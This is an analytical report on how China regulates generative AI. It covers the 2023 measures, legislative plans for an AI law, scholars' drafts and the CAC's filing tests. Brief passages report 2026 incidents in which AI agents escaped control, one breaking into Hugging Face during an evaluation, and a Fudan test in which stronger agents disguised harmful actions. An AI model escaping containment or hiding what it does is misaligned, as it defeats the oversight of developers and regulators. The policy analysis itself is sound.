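| Training data | Art. 7: providers ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Art. 7: providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
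| Security assessment and filing | Art. 6: every service offered to the public | Art. 17: services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Art. 9: users must give their real identity | Art. 9: providers sign a service agreement with registered users |
| Overuse | Art. 10: prevent excessive reliance and addiction in all users | Art. 10: prevent them in minors |
| Profiling | Art. 11: no profiling from users' inputs and usage | Ban removed |
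| Forbidden output | Art. 15: retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Art. 14: stop, remove, correct and report it; no three-month deadline |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Art. 20: fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of service | Art. 21: warning, criticism, order to correct, suspension; no fine |

The changes to Articles 4 and 7 mattered most to developers. Language models regularly produce false statements, and no company knew how to prevent this or how to verify text gathered from millions of websites. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the change as a move from duties about results to duties about conduct. A provider that made a reasonable effort could now comply even if its chatbot produced false statements.

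The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) lists the exemption for research and internal use among the four major changes. The final text makes the exemption explicit, but it may have clarified the rule without relaxing it much. The Chinese sentence in the draft is ambiguous and can also mean that the rule applies to people who develop or use generative AI in order to serve the public.

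Removing the fine took little power from regulators, because Article 21 still refers to the heavier penalties in existing laws. The CAC also kept the political requirement that generated content reflect core socialist values, and the final text extends this duty to users as well as providers. A new Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help.

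Sun and Zeng say that Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk pressed for the changes, along with research institutes tied to MIIT and other authorities. They infer this influence partly from public statements on the draft, so their account is plausible but does not document lobbying. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, also attribute the substantial revisions to public feedback.

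Other ministries had a motive as well. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final version, including the NDRC, MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which are responsible for growth and research. Three of the new articles promote the industry, with support for chips, computing power, shared data and new applications. Sun and Zeng read the final text as giving the CAC a smaller role and giving the other bodies the job of promoting AI.

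The timing also suggests that the leaders played a part. On 28 April 2023, 17 days after the draft came out, the Politburo told officials to value the development of general-purpose AI, foster innovation and guard against risks. The public could comment until 10 May, and the CAC approved a revised version on 23 May. Thirteen days is a short time to digest comments on such a technical text, so officials had probably already decided on much of the retreat. The Politburo's statement made the retreat easier, whether or not it was the cause.

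Premier Li Qiang's better-known show of support for the big internet companies came too late to explain the softening. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported on 12 July that he had given them a boost "from the very top", but the CAC had approved its text seven weeks earlier. Still, the boost and the approval were both part of the same policy shift, as the government looked to technology companies to help a weak recovery after the pandemic. Xinhua's official announcement, *China moves to support generative AI, regulate applications* (2023), put support before regulation.

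Some of the strictness returned within months through the filing procedure. Sheehan found that regulators did not accept a company's filing until they were satisfied with its model. In October 2023 a standards body proposed that over 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. A foreign reader relying on the July text alone would have underestimated how strict regulation was.

### Platforms, gene editing and the property tax

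The action against internet platforms began with Jack Ma's speech of late October 2020, which led to the suspension of Ant Group's stock market listing within two weeks. SAMR published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms on 10 November. The Politburo called for stronger antitrust work and for preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital" a month later, on 11 December. On 24 December SAMR opened a case against Alibaba, and in April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about 2.8 billion US dollars) under a law passed in 2007.

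SAMR did not need a new rule for that because it already had a powerful law, which it had rarely used against internet companies. The change at the top made the law safe to use. A regulator that wanted to punish an AI developer after an accident might similarly use the Cybersecurity Law or the Data Security Law before any rule on loss of control existed.

Leaders can also end a campaign without repealing any rules. In April 2022, with the economy slowing, the Politburo asked officials to complete the "rectification" of platforms and move to routine supervision. Two months later, the legislature passed the tougher Anti-Monopoly Law, so companies faced stricter law and milder enforcement at the same time. A count of new rules would miss the change in enforcement.

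Gene editing is a closer parallel to loss of control of AI, because the danger came from a laboratory. In late November 2018, it became public that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Ethical guidelines from 2003 already prohibited implanting research embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

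In December 2020, 25 months after the scandal, the legislature made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos, with up to seven years in prison. The clause had first appeared in the bill ten weeks earlier. The National Health Commission had published a draft regulation on research with new biomedical technologies in February 2019, but the Premier did not sign it until September 2025, and it took effect in May 2026. The regulation covered a whole medical industry that China wants to build, while the criminal ban affected almost no legitimate businesses, which probably explains much of the difference in speed.

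The affair may also have led, indirectly, to mandatory ethics review of AI research. In July 2019 a Party commission under Xi approved plans for a national committee on research ethics. In March 2022 the Central Committee and State Council issued general instructions on the ethics of science, and Sheehan notes that AI was one of three areas of particular concern, along with the life sciences and medicine. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other bodies issued ethics-review measures for AI. Concordia AI reports that universities, institutes and companies must set up committees to review projects before they begin. It also reports that the final version dropped the draft's limit to institutions "where conditions permit", which made the requirement stricter.

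The property tax is the case in which a leader's statement did not lead to a law. On 17 August 2021 Xi told a Party commission to advance legislation on the tax "actively and steadily" and to carry out pilots. The journal Qiushi published the speech on 16 October, and a week later the NPC Standing Committee authorised the State Council to run pilots for five years. Then home sales fell and the developer Evergrande defaulted. On 16 March 2022 the Ministry of Finance announced that conditions were not right for extending the pilots that year. In September 2023 the legislature left the tax out of its new five-year legislative plan, although the previous plan had included it.

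Xi had named the subject and the instrument, and the legislature had acted on his request within ten weeks. He asked for more in that speech than in his July 2026 remarks on loss of control, which named no law or agency. But the tax would have hurt urban families, who keep much of their wealth in housing, and local governments that depended on land sales, at an especially bad time for both. Officials could justify delaying it by citing another of the leadership's goals, keeping the economy stable.

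### Whether the statement came first

In two cases, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, a leadership text on the specific subject preceded the draft AI rules. The CAC had been working on both subjects since 2019 at the latest, and Sheehan credits it with getting them into the Central Committee's outline. So although the outline came before the drafts, it was partly the work of the agency that later wrote them.

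On generative AI and on platforms, the regulator's draft came before the Politburo's statement. On gene editing, the health ministry published its draft after the scandal but before Xi's commission met. The property tax was also an old idea. Shanghai and Chongqing had been testing a version since 2011, and the Central Committee had asked for faster legislation in 2013. The labelling rules grew out of the CAC's earlier rules. The origins of the companion rule are less clear, but no leadership text in the table mentions companions.

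The statements still had effects. The 2020 outline gave the CAC a mandate that other ministries had to respect, and the Politburo's words on platforms made it politically safer for SAMR to impose a record fine. The April 2023 statement instead strengthened those who wanted a lighter rule. Leaders' statements seem to matter most when they change the balance of power between ministries that are already arguing.

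Loss of control has a similar history. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that ethical norms from September 2021, written by an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, demanded that AI stay under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated this demand in almost the same words in October 2023. In July 2024 the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, and its document discussed generative AI content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, though not necessarily the ones that worry foreign researchers.

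The idea moved up from specialists to the leadership, much as the issue of recommendation algorithms did, but a draft did not follow as quickly. The synthetic media rule, the slowest of the five, took 24 months from the Central Committee's outline to the final text. By early December 2026, more than 28 months after the Third Plenum, the measures on loss of control were still mostly guidance, standards and drafts. This counts against a forecast that simply extends the record of the CAC's content rules.

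### What the successful cases share

Most of the successful cases had a visible harm, a willing regulator, and little damage to growth, or at least damage that the drafters could reduce. The property tax did not meet the last condition. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on a small, hand-picked sample. The five AI cases are all existing rules, so they can't be used to estimate how often attempts fail. The national AI law, which the State Council put on its agenda in 2023 and has not yet sent to the legislature, would be a second failure so far. It is also easy to decide afterwards that a harm was "visible" or a regulator "willing". A fairer test would count how many of all the items in the Central Committee's 2020 outline became binding rules.

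Loss of control only partly has the first feature. The escapes of OpenAI's agents and of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026 gave Chinese officials real events to cite, but caused far less public anger than the treatment of delivery riders or the birth of gene-edited babies. This matters because the CAC, which monitors and censors online discussion, reacts strongly to public outcry, and few people complain online about a model that misbehaved in a test. A serious accident at a Chinese company could change that within days, as the He Jiankui affair did for gene editing.

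Some officials are willing to take on AI risk, but it is not clear that any one agency is responsible for it. Wang Lihong's remarks in September suggest that at least part of the CAC wants that responsibility, but the CAC is weak on technical matters. Sheehan describes a meeting about recommendation algorithms at which its officials understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors. Officials have learned a good deal since, but checking whether a model can escape a sandbox is harder than checking its political output. In 2024 Sheehan saw several parts of the state competing to lead on AI governance and thought this competition would slow the creation of any dedicated safety institute.

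How much a rule would slow growth depends on what it requires. Reporting a dangerous incident to a regulator is a small burden, and only a few companies train frontier models. A requirement to get permission before each large training run would slow the companies that China counts on to catch up with the United States. Policy advisers in Beijing often say that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and the growth ministries would surely say the same when negotiating such a rule.

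The two gene-editing rules suggest that a narrow ban with criminal penalties could pass quickly after a shock, while a licensing system for research could take most of a decade. But the comparison probably makes an AI ban look more likely than it is. Hardly any legitimate laboratory wanted to implant edited embryos, whereas AI companies want to build agents that act on their own for longer, and lawmakers would have to define when that becomes a crime.

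## The plans and drafts for a national AI law

Only the national legislature could make it a crime to release a dangerous model. A licence for training frontier models would need at least a State Council regulation or decision, because the Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create permit requirements in departmental rules. This may be why the CAC calls its procedure for chatbots a filing, although it works much like a licence. The strictest rules China could adopt on severe AI risk therefore depend on the legislature and the State Council, which publish their plans in advance and have included AI in them since 2023.

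### From an "AI law" to "healthy development"

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each issue a legislative plan every year. The Standing Committee also adopts a five-year plan early in its term and reports on its work each March. The table shows the wording on AI in these documents.

| Date | Document | Wording on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | State Council plan | A draft "AI law", in preparation |
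| Sept 2023 | Standing Committee five-year plan | Laws to advance the "healthy development" of AI, if the Party's decisions require them |
| May 2024 | State Council plan | The draft "AI law" again, still in preparation |
| Mar 2025 | Standing Committee work report | "Intensify research" on AI legislation |
| May 2025 | State Council plan | "Advance" legislative work on the healthy development of AI |
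| Mar 2026 | Standing Committee work report | "Strengthen research" on AI legislation |
| Apr 2026 | Standing Committee plan for the year | The healthy development of AI, as a subject for research and drafting |
| May 2026 | State Council plan | "Accelerate comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI |

A few months after the release of ChatGPT, the State Council promised to work towards an "Artificial Intelligence Law", an announcement that DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) describes as quiet. It listed the same bill in 2024, but in 2025 it replaced that specific title with the phrase the Standing Committee had used since September 2023. At the end of 2025, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, judged that an AI law was still under consideration but not an urgent priority.

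The new phrase, "legislation for the healthy development of AI", is much easier to satisfy than a promise to pass an AI law. If the government promised an AI law and none appeared, the failure would be obvious. Officials can satisfy the new phrase with a statute on data and computing power, or with a few clauses in laws on other subjects. The phrase also makes development the purpose, though "healthy" leaves some room for safety.

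The wording on AI legislation in the Standing Committee's work reports hardly changed in the meantime. In March 2025 the committee promised to "intensify research" on it, China Daily reported. A year later it promised to "strengthen" that research, according to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences.

In May 2026 the State Council became a little more definite in its annual legislative work plan. The law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026), in *China's 2026 legislative work plan*, identifies "comprehensive legislation" as new since the 2025 plan. The Central Committee approved the plan, according to techieray's newsletter on AI regulation, *Ctrl+AI+Reg* (2026). "Comprehensive" suggests one broad text, although the State Council still gave no title. The plan also lists data, computing power, algorithms, data property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and the main uses of AI, according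 to MLex's summary, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The list omits loss of control, but the State Council wrote it two months before Xi's speech.

### What a place in a plan is worth

The Party's central leadership must approve each five-year plan, but the legislature can adjust it later. The current plan, which NPC Observer has translated in full, sorts projects by how ready they are. Category I has 79 bills for which conditions are "relatively ripe", and drafters are supposed to submit them before the legislature's term ends in March 2028. Category II has 51 bills that officials should work on "without delay" and submit once conditions are ripe. Category III lists about a dozen broad subjects that need more research. For each bill in the first two categories, the plan names a body that must draft or submit it.

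These categories have predicted fairly well which projects the legislature reviews. The two previous legislatures reviewed on average about 75% of their Category I projects and 25% of their Category II projects, though they did not pass all of them (NPC Observer, 2023). The current legislature is on a similar course. In May 2026 Huang Wei, a legislative official, reportedly said that 58 of the 79 Category I projects were done (GMT8 Press, *The 2026 legislative work plan*, 2026, citing a financial news site).

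AI is not one of the 79 bills, so the 75% figure does not apply to an AI law. AI appears in a closing paragraph of Category I, beside national defence and national security, as a subject on which the legislature will schedule bills "at the appropriate time". No body is assigned to draft an AI law. The paragraph is still some evidence that a law may come, since AI was only in Category III under the previous plan, and the last legislature passed a fair number of military and security laws under similar wording. But NPC Observer warns that the paragraph gives AI legislation priority without guaranteeing that lawmakers will ever consider a bill.

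The Standing Committee's plan for 2026 lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for first review. Below these are "preparatory" projects. AI comes at the very end of them, after 22 laws listed by title, in a clause that also covers taxation, support for agriculture and cyberbullying. The bodies concerned should "promptly" research and draft legislation on these subjects, and the Standing Committee will schedule reviews "as circumstances warrant" (*shiqing*).

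That is about the weakest commitment the plan contains, but other projects with low priority in the plan have still moved forward. On 29 July the CAC published a draft law on cyberbullying, including abuse that uses AI, as AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) reports. In August lawmakers reviewed a change to the Lawyers Law, although it too was only a preparatory project. They also gave a second reading to a revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law, which the plan does not name. The Standing Committee could find time for an AI bill if the State Council submitted one, but no ministry has a text that the others will accept.

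The State Council's list of draft laws is a better place to look for a national AI law. ADVANT Nctm found that 12 of the 16 draft laws on the 2025 list were finished by June 2026. An AI law will be much more likely once the State Council puts one on that list and names a ministry to write it.

### What officials promised in 2026

In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised only faster research on AI legislation. Her ministry vets draft laws for the State Council before they go to the legislature. On 27 May her deputy, Wu Zeng, went slightly further. Global Times reported in English that China would "accelerate legislation" on AI, but the Chinese wording, as given by China Central Television (2026), was *jiakuai yanjiu tuijin*, to "speed up studying and advancing" comprehensive legislation. The ministry is therefore still studying a law and may be a long way from finishing one.

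Wu put AI under the heading of promoting innovation, together with the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. She also praised the "small incision" method, in which the government writes short laws and regulations on narrow problems to respond quickly. A comprehensive AI law would be an exception to that method.

The most detailed statement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. According to iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), Wang said that China would speed up AI legislation, support data, computing power and algorithms, and regulate the most important uses. This closely follows the State Council's plan from May. Wang then added several things:

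- safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of an AI system, from development to use
- disclosure of safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities by developers and operators
- transition periods and guidance to make compliance easier
- regulatory sandboxes for particular industries, in which companies can try out products under looser rules while a regulator watches
- regular reviews to remove provisions that have gone out of date

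The life-cycle standards could matter most for severe risk, because they would apply while a company is still training and testing a model, a stage the 2023 generative AI measures largely leave out. But Wang spoke only of standards and norms, which may stay voluntary.

Disclosure is closer to a legal duty. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese account of the same press conference, reports Wang as saying that companies "must" disclose. iFeng's Chinese version adds that they should do so on their own initiative (*zhudong*), which sounds more like an expectation than an order. Neither version includes a deadline, a penalty or an agency to receive the reports.

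Wang's promise of transition periods is a better clue that officials have binding rules in mind, because companies hardly need time to adapt to voluntary guidance. Sandboxes likewise make sense only if there are rules to relax. Both suggest that the NDRC expects binding duties and is already considering how to soften them.

Both news reports present the announcement as a response to the danger of AI escaping control, and iFeng lists the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither report quotes Wang on that danger. In the remarks they quote, Wang also promised to keep encouraging open AI development through 2030 and to watch for job losses.

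None of this had produced a public draft by early December 2026. Legal 500 said in the summer that no official draft existed, and three months later Wang was still promising to speed up the work. The Standing Committee session that ended on 6 November adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. It also ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua, so China joined an international body on AI before its lawmakers had seen a domestic bill. Delegates to the National People's Congress have proposed AI laws, but Changhao, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, found no meaningful news of them in the committees' reports for 2025.

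Officials may well have an unpublished draft, since ministries usually circulate drafts among themselves first. If so, the law could advance quickly once the draft is published. The revision of the Water Law, for example, went from public consultation at the end of April 2026 to a second reading in August. The current legislature's term ends in March 2028, but that is only a soft deadline, because bills can carry over. The current legislature took over 14 of the 15 bills that were pending when the last one finished.

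### The scholars' drafts

Two groups of legal scholars have drafted complete AI laws on their own initiative. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the team that published a "model law" in August 2023. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led the rival draft. Neither has legal force, but the drafters advise on policy, and their texts are the most concrete evidence of what a Chinese AI law might contain.

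Zhou Hui's model law would require a company to get a government permit before developing or releasing anything on a "negative list". Anything else would need no permit. Because the requirement covers development, it could apply to a dangerous model that is never released. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI criticized the draft in DigiChina's forum for being vague about how officials would compile the list. They could put every frontier model on it, or only a few sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis.

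The model law also sets special rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build many products. Article 43 would require a yearly "social responsibility report" on each one from an independent body made up mainly of outsiders. Articles 25 and 50 call for human control through both human oversight and technical measures, even when an AI system is operating autonomously. Few Chinese legal texts come so close to a duty to prevent loss of control. But AI systems can change within weeks, so a yearly report is a slow check, and inspectors would need a technical standard before they could test for "human control".

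Legal 500 adds that the model law would create a dedicated AI regulator. This would settle which agency is responsible for a runaway model, since none clearly is now. It would also take work from the CAC, MIIT and perhaps others, so this is probably among the first provisions that ministries would negotiate out of a real bill.

Zhang's draft sets duties according to risk and proposes stronger governance of advanced systems. According to Legal 500, it has a more comprehensive framework for liability, the rules on who pays when AI does harm. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without the state having to inspect every model. It works less well for disasters, because a company can't pay for damage worth many times its assets and a court can act only after the harm. Zhou's permits would therefore do more to prevent a loss of control over AI.

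The two drafters hold similar views on open-source models. In an article in *Science* that they wrote with other experts, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, they praised Chinese regulation for exempting scientific research and the open release of models. They also noted the "extreme risks" of misuse and suggested "a more cautious approach" for frontier models, as AI Safety in China reports. An AI law in this spirit would probably exempt most open-source developers, but not those who release the most capable models. The participation of Alibaba and DeepSeek employees is notable because both companies publish models of that kind.

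Zhou went further in an essay published in late 2025, arguing that the State Council should have a legal "safety valve", a power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI. He cited scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and wanted strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power. China's leaders could presumably stop a project today without such a law, but with one, companies would know when to expect an order and officials would know they are allowed to give it. Zhou, theללproposal's main advocate, doesn't expect the safety valve in the first version of a comprehensive law, since he lists it among measures to take after that law has passed.

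Scholars' drafts can also have little influence on the final law. In 2005 a team including Zhou Hanhua, another scholar at the academy, wrote a draft law on personal information at the request of a government office. The project then stalled for years. When the Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021, it contained little of the team's work, because technology and law had changed. More expert drafts of an AI law were circulating by autumn 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered them in its brief of 15 October. These drafts show that specialists still expect or want a law, but they are little evidence of when ministries will agree on one.

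### Adding AI to other laws

China can also regulate AI by adding clauses to existing laws, and it has made more progress this way. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, directs the state to support AI and supervise its risks. Its closest reference to severe risk is that the state "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*).

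Lawmakers put the article in a chapter on support and promotion, separate from companies' duties. The article does not require developers to test models, report incidents or keep systems contained.

Article 20 may still be useful to regulators. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry cannot impose new duties on companies without a basis in a national law or a State Council regulation or decision. In Legal 500's view, Article 20 provides that basis for future AI rules. The CAC could, for example, cite its words on risk monitoring in a rule that obliges developers to report escapes. A ministry that disliked the rule could object that a sentence about what the state does gives nobody power over a company. A clearer article would make it easier for the CAC to answer that objection.

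The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law is more ambitious. Lawmakers received it in August 2026, and it has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The current law is written for a human driver who holds a licence and collects penalty points, so lawmakers have to decide who takes the driver's legal place when a car drives itself.

The revision was slow even though it concerns only one kind of machine and the regulator has handled cars for decades. It was in the previous legislature's five-year plan, moved up to Category I in 2023, and missed the State Council's target for 2025. An AI law would be harder because it would involve more ministries and there is no agreed list of the machines it would cover.

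General-purpose models also fit badly into a law on a single sector. The same model can write advertising, control a warehouse and search for weaknesses in a power company's network. Duties on severe risk would have to go into a law that applies across sectors, such as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law or the Emergency Response Law. That is quite possible, but so far lawmakers have written detailed AI provisions for cars and only general ones for cybersecurity.

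### One law or many

*AI governance calls for effective legislation* (China Daily, 2026) interviews Zhi Zhenfeng, a colleague of Zhou Hui's at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Dai Xin of Peking University, and merges their answers. They want rules for particular sectors first, and a national law once conditions allow. They argue that AI's uses differ so much that a single law would be too general to solve anyone's problem, and that court cases, local laws and pilot schemes give lawmakers experience to build on. For now, their priority is to remove barriers to AI development and fill gaps in the law on data, intellectual property and liability.

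The fate of the 2005 privacy draft supports those who favor delay. So does Article 20, which requires little because it had to be acceptable to everyone. Some specialists would add that loss of control is not yet urgent. In November 2025 CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, gave it "medium-low" priority because it would be extremely harmful but was unlikely in the near term. That was before the escapes of 2026, which may have changed some minds. The other reason for delay is growth, which probably matters most to the economic ministries.

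Zhou Hui replies that the present system of broad principles, sector rules and low-level regulations is badly coordinated, leaves authority unclear and is weakly enforced. He argues that China can't develop AI first and regulate it later, because the risks affect the whole system and could be very large. He also thinks a national law would give China more influence over international rules. But he admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs one.

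Zhi and Dai partly concede the point about authority. They want the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments to move into higher-level legislation "when appropriate", so that regulators can enforce them better. They list this as a priority for the next three to five years, which could mean as late as 2031. They therefore disagree with Zhou mostly about the order of events and whether the state can wait to learn from experience.

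For most uses of AI, regulators can probably correct weak rules after problems appear. If a rule on companion chatbots is too weak, they will hear complaints and tighten it. Severe accidents are different, because the first one may do great harm, and regulators still have few cases to learn from in which a model escaped and did little harm. This is a reason for early duties on the handful of companies that train frontier models, such as reporting escapes and testing containment before a model gets access to outside systems.

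Those duties could go into a State Council regulation or an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, either of which would probably be quicker than a comprehensive law. A broad law "for the healthy development of AI" would have to cover data, computing power, copyright, liability and jobs, and its drafters could easily give loss of control one general sentence. They might also use it to simplify the rules for companies. The *Science* article that Zhou and Zhang signed recommends harmonising and simplifying existing rules, perhaps through a consolidated AI law, which might leave ordinary developers with fewer duties than they have now.

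## The rules already in force and how they are applied

While officials study a comprehensive law, the CAC already decides whether a chatbot can be released to the Chinese public. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a discussion from July 2026, Matt Sheehan recalls that in 2023, the first year of filing, companies held back new models for three to six months until regulators were ready. He describes the early approvals as essentially licences and the later ones as more like registration. The CAC has therefore delayed AI models across the industry before, although its concern then was the content they would produce.

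### How a chatbot gets through filing

If a Shanghai company trains its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China, it has to file with regulators, because a chatbot that discusses news and politics with millions of users can shape public opinion. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "dual filing", in which the company files its algorithms with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office. If the company had only built an app on another company's filed model, it could register with the local cyberspace office instead.

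*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the recommended standard with the 31 risks, sets the numerical thresholds. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued it, and it has been in effect since 1 November 2025. Before collecting training data from a website or dataset, a company takes a sample, and it must not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, it samples the data again and then filters all of it.

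The company also writes its own test questions. It must have a bank of 2,000 for checking the model's answers, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the other risks. It must have another 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that the model should answer. The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive topic.

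| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data for each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
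| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% mark applies to the model's own answers, before any separate filter removes bad ones. The company must also screen what users type and suspend users who keep entering forbidden material.

The company then submits its results through the provincial office. According to Sheehan, it also gives the CAC accounts and API access (a way to query the model from a program) so that officials can run their own tests. At least in the past, companies have not had to hand over model weights, the trained parameters. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a national list and gives it a number, which the company must display to users.

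After an important update, the company has to reassess the model, but it does so in-house. CSET's translators of the standard doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

A company that launches without filing risks suspension, or heavier penalties under other laws. Since January 2026, for example, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million US dollars) for the most serious violations. A large developer would probably lose much more than that if it lost its Chinese users for a few months.

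By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions that use a filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These figures do not count models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes. Filed services totalled 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the CAC accepted almost 500 more in the next ten months.

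In September and October alone, it accepted 133, or more than two a day. Officials can hardly study each one closely at that rate, which fits Sheehan's comparison with registration. Outsiders cannot calculate how many applications fail, because the notices list only accepted services.

Filing can still delay a very large company. Apple's AI features reached American users in October 2024, but "Apple Intelligence" completed its Chinese filing only on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026). Its filing number contains the digits 20250616. If they are the date the application entered the system, 16 June 2025, Apple waited almost 13 months. The CAC may not be responsible for the whole delay, because Apple also had to arrange for a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, to supply part of the service.

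Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 124 filings in July and August. Seven were for services on phones, including Apple's. Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun followed in September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). A model that runs on the phone can work without a connection to the company's servers, so the standard requires it to keep safety logs and to update its list of forbidden words whenever the phone goes online. The CAC has thus adapted filing to a new kind of product without a new law.

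### What the tests look for

Eight of the 31 risks come under "core socialist values". They include subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false information and damage to the national image. Nine concern discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, gender or health. Five are commercial, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven involve other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine and critical infrastructure.

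The standard doesn't require any question about making a nerve agent. A company could include one under terrorism, or under the catch-all for illegal content, and the model would then have to refuse it. No item on the list concerns a model's ability to break into computers, help design a pathogen or act against its developer. The cybersecurity clauses cover attacks on the model, such as hidden backdoors and data theft, but not attacks the model could carry out.

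TC260 had warned of these dangers in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document that the drafters of the 2025 standard worked from. It told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. It attached no test to the warning, and the requirements of the 2025 standard do not repeat it.

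The regulators issued that standard on 25 April 2025, the day Xi told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented" risks. The drafters had finished their work by then, so the timing doesn't mean they ignored him. TC260 may also have preferred to handle severe risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Still, the standard companies have to satisfy became longer and more exact about content but lost its only passage on severe risk.

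Adding to the existing question banks would not be enough to fill that gap. The table compares the closest checks in the standard with what a useful test would need.

| Danger | Nearest check in the standard | What a useful test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Inspections of the model and its code for backdoors and weaknesses | A practice network for the model to attack, with hacking tools and many hours to try |
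| Biological weapon | Refusal of questions that invite illegal content | Biologists who can judge whether the model would get a novice past the hard steps, and secrecy for the results |
| Loss of control | Separation of the training system from the system that serves users, to prevent data leaks | A sealed environment in which the model acts as an agent, with full logs of what it tries |

Chinese researchers know how to build such tests. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes one from a team around Yang Min of Fudan University. The test places an agent in a simulated workplace, where the files, databases and tools run as real code and a language model plays the people. Weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing. A set of questions would not reveal this behaviour, because it appears only when the model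 has a task and the means to carry it out.

Tests for severe risk have to measure what a model can do after a determined person removes its safeguards, whereas the filing tests measure how it tends to respond to questions. A model can refuse all 300 forbidden questions and still be capable of answering them, and anyone who downloads its weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Testers would therefore want a version that doesn't refuse, which a company's ordinary API doesn't provide.

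The pass marks would have to change too. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable if they are slurs or historical errors, but a single workable plan for releasing a pathogen could lead to disaster.

### Models that need no filing

Because the 2023 measures do not cover internal use, a developer can train a model, let its own engineers use it for months and connect it to outside systems without filing. This is probably the most serious gap for loss-of-control risk. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, and a Chinese company running the same evaluation would not have needed the CAC's acceptance first.

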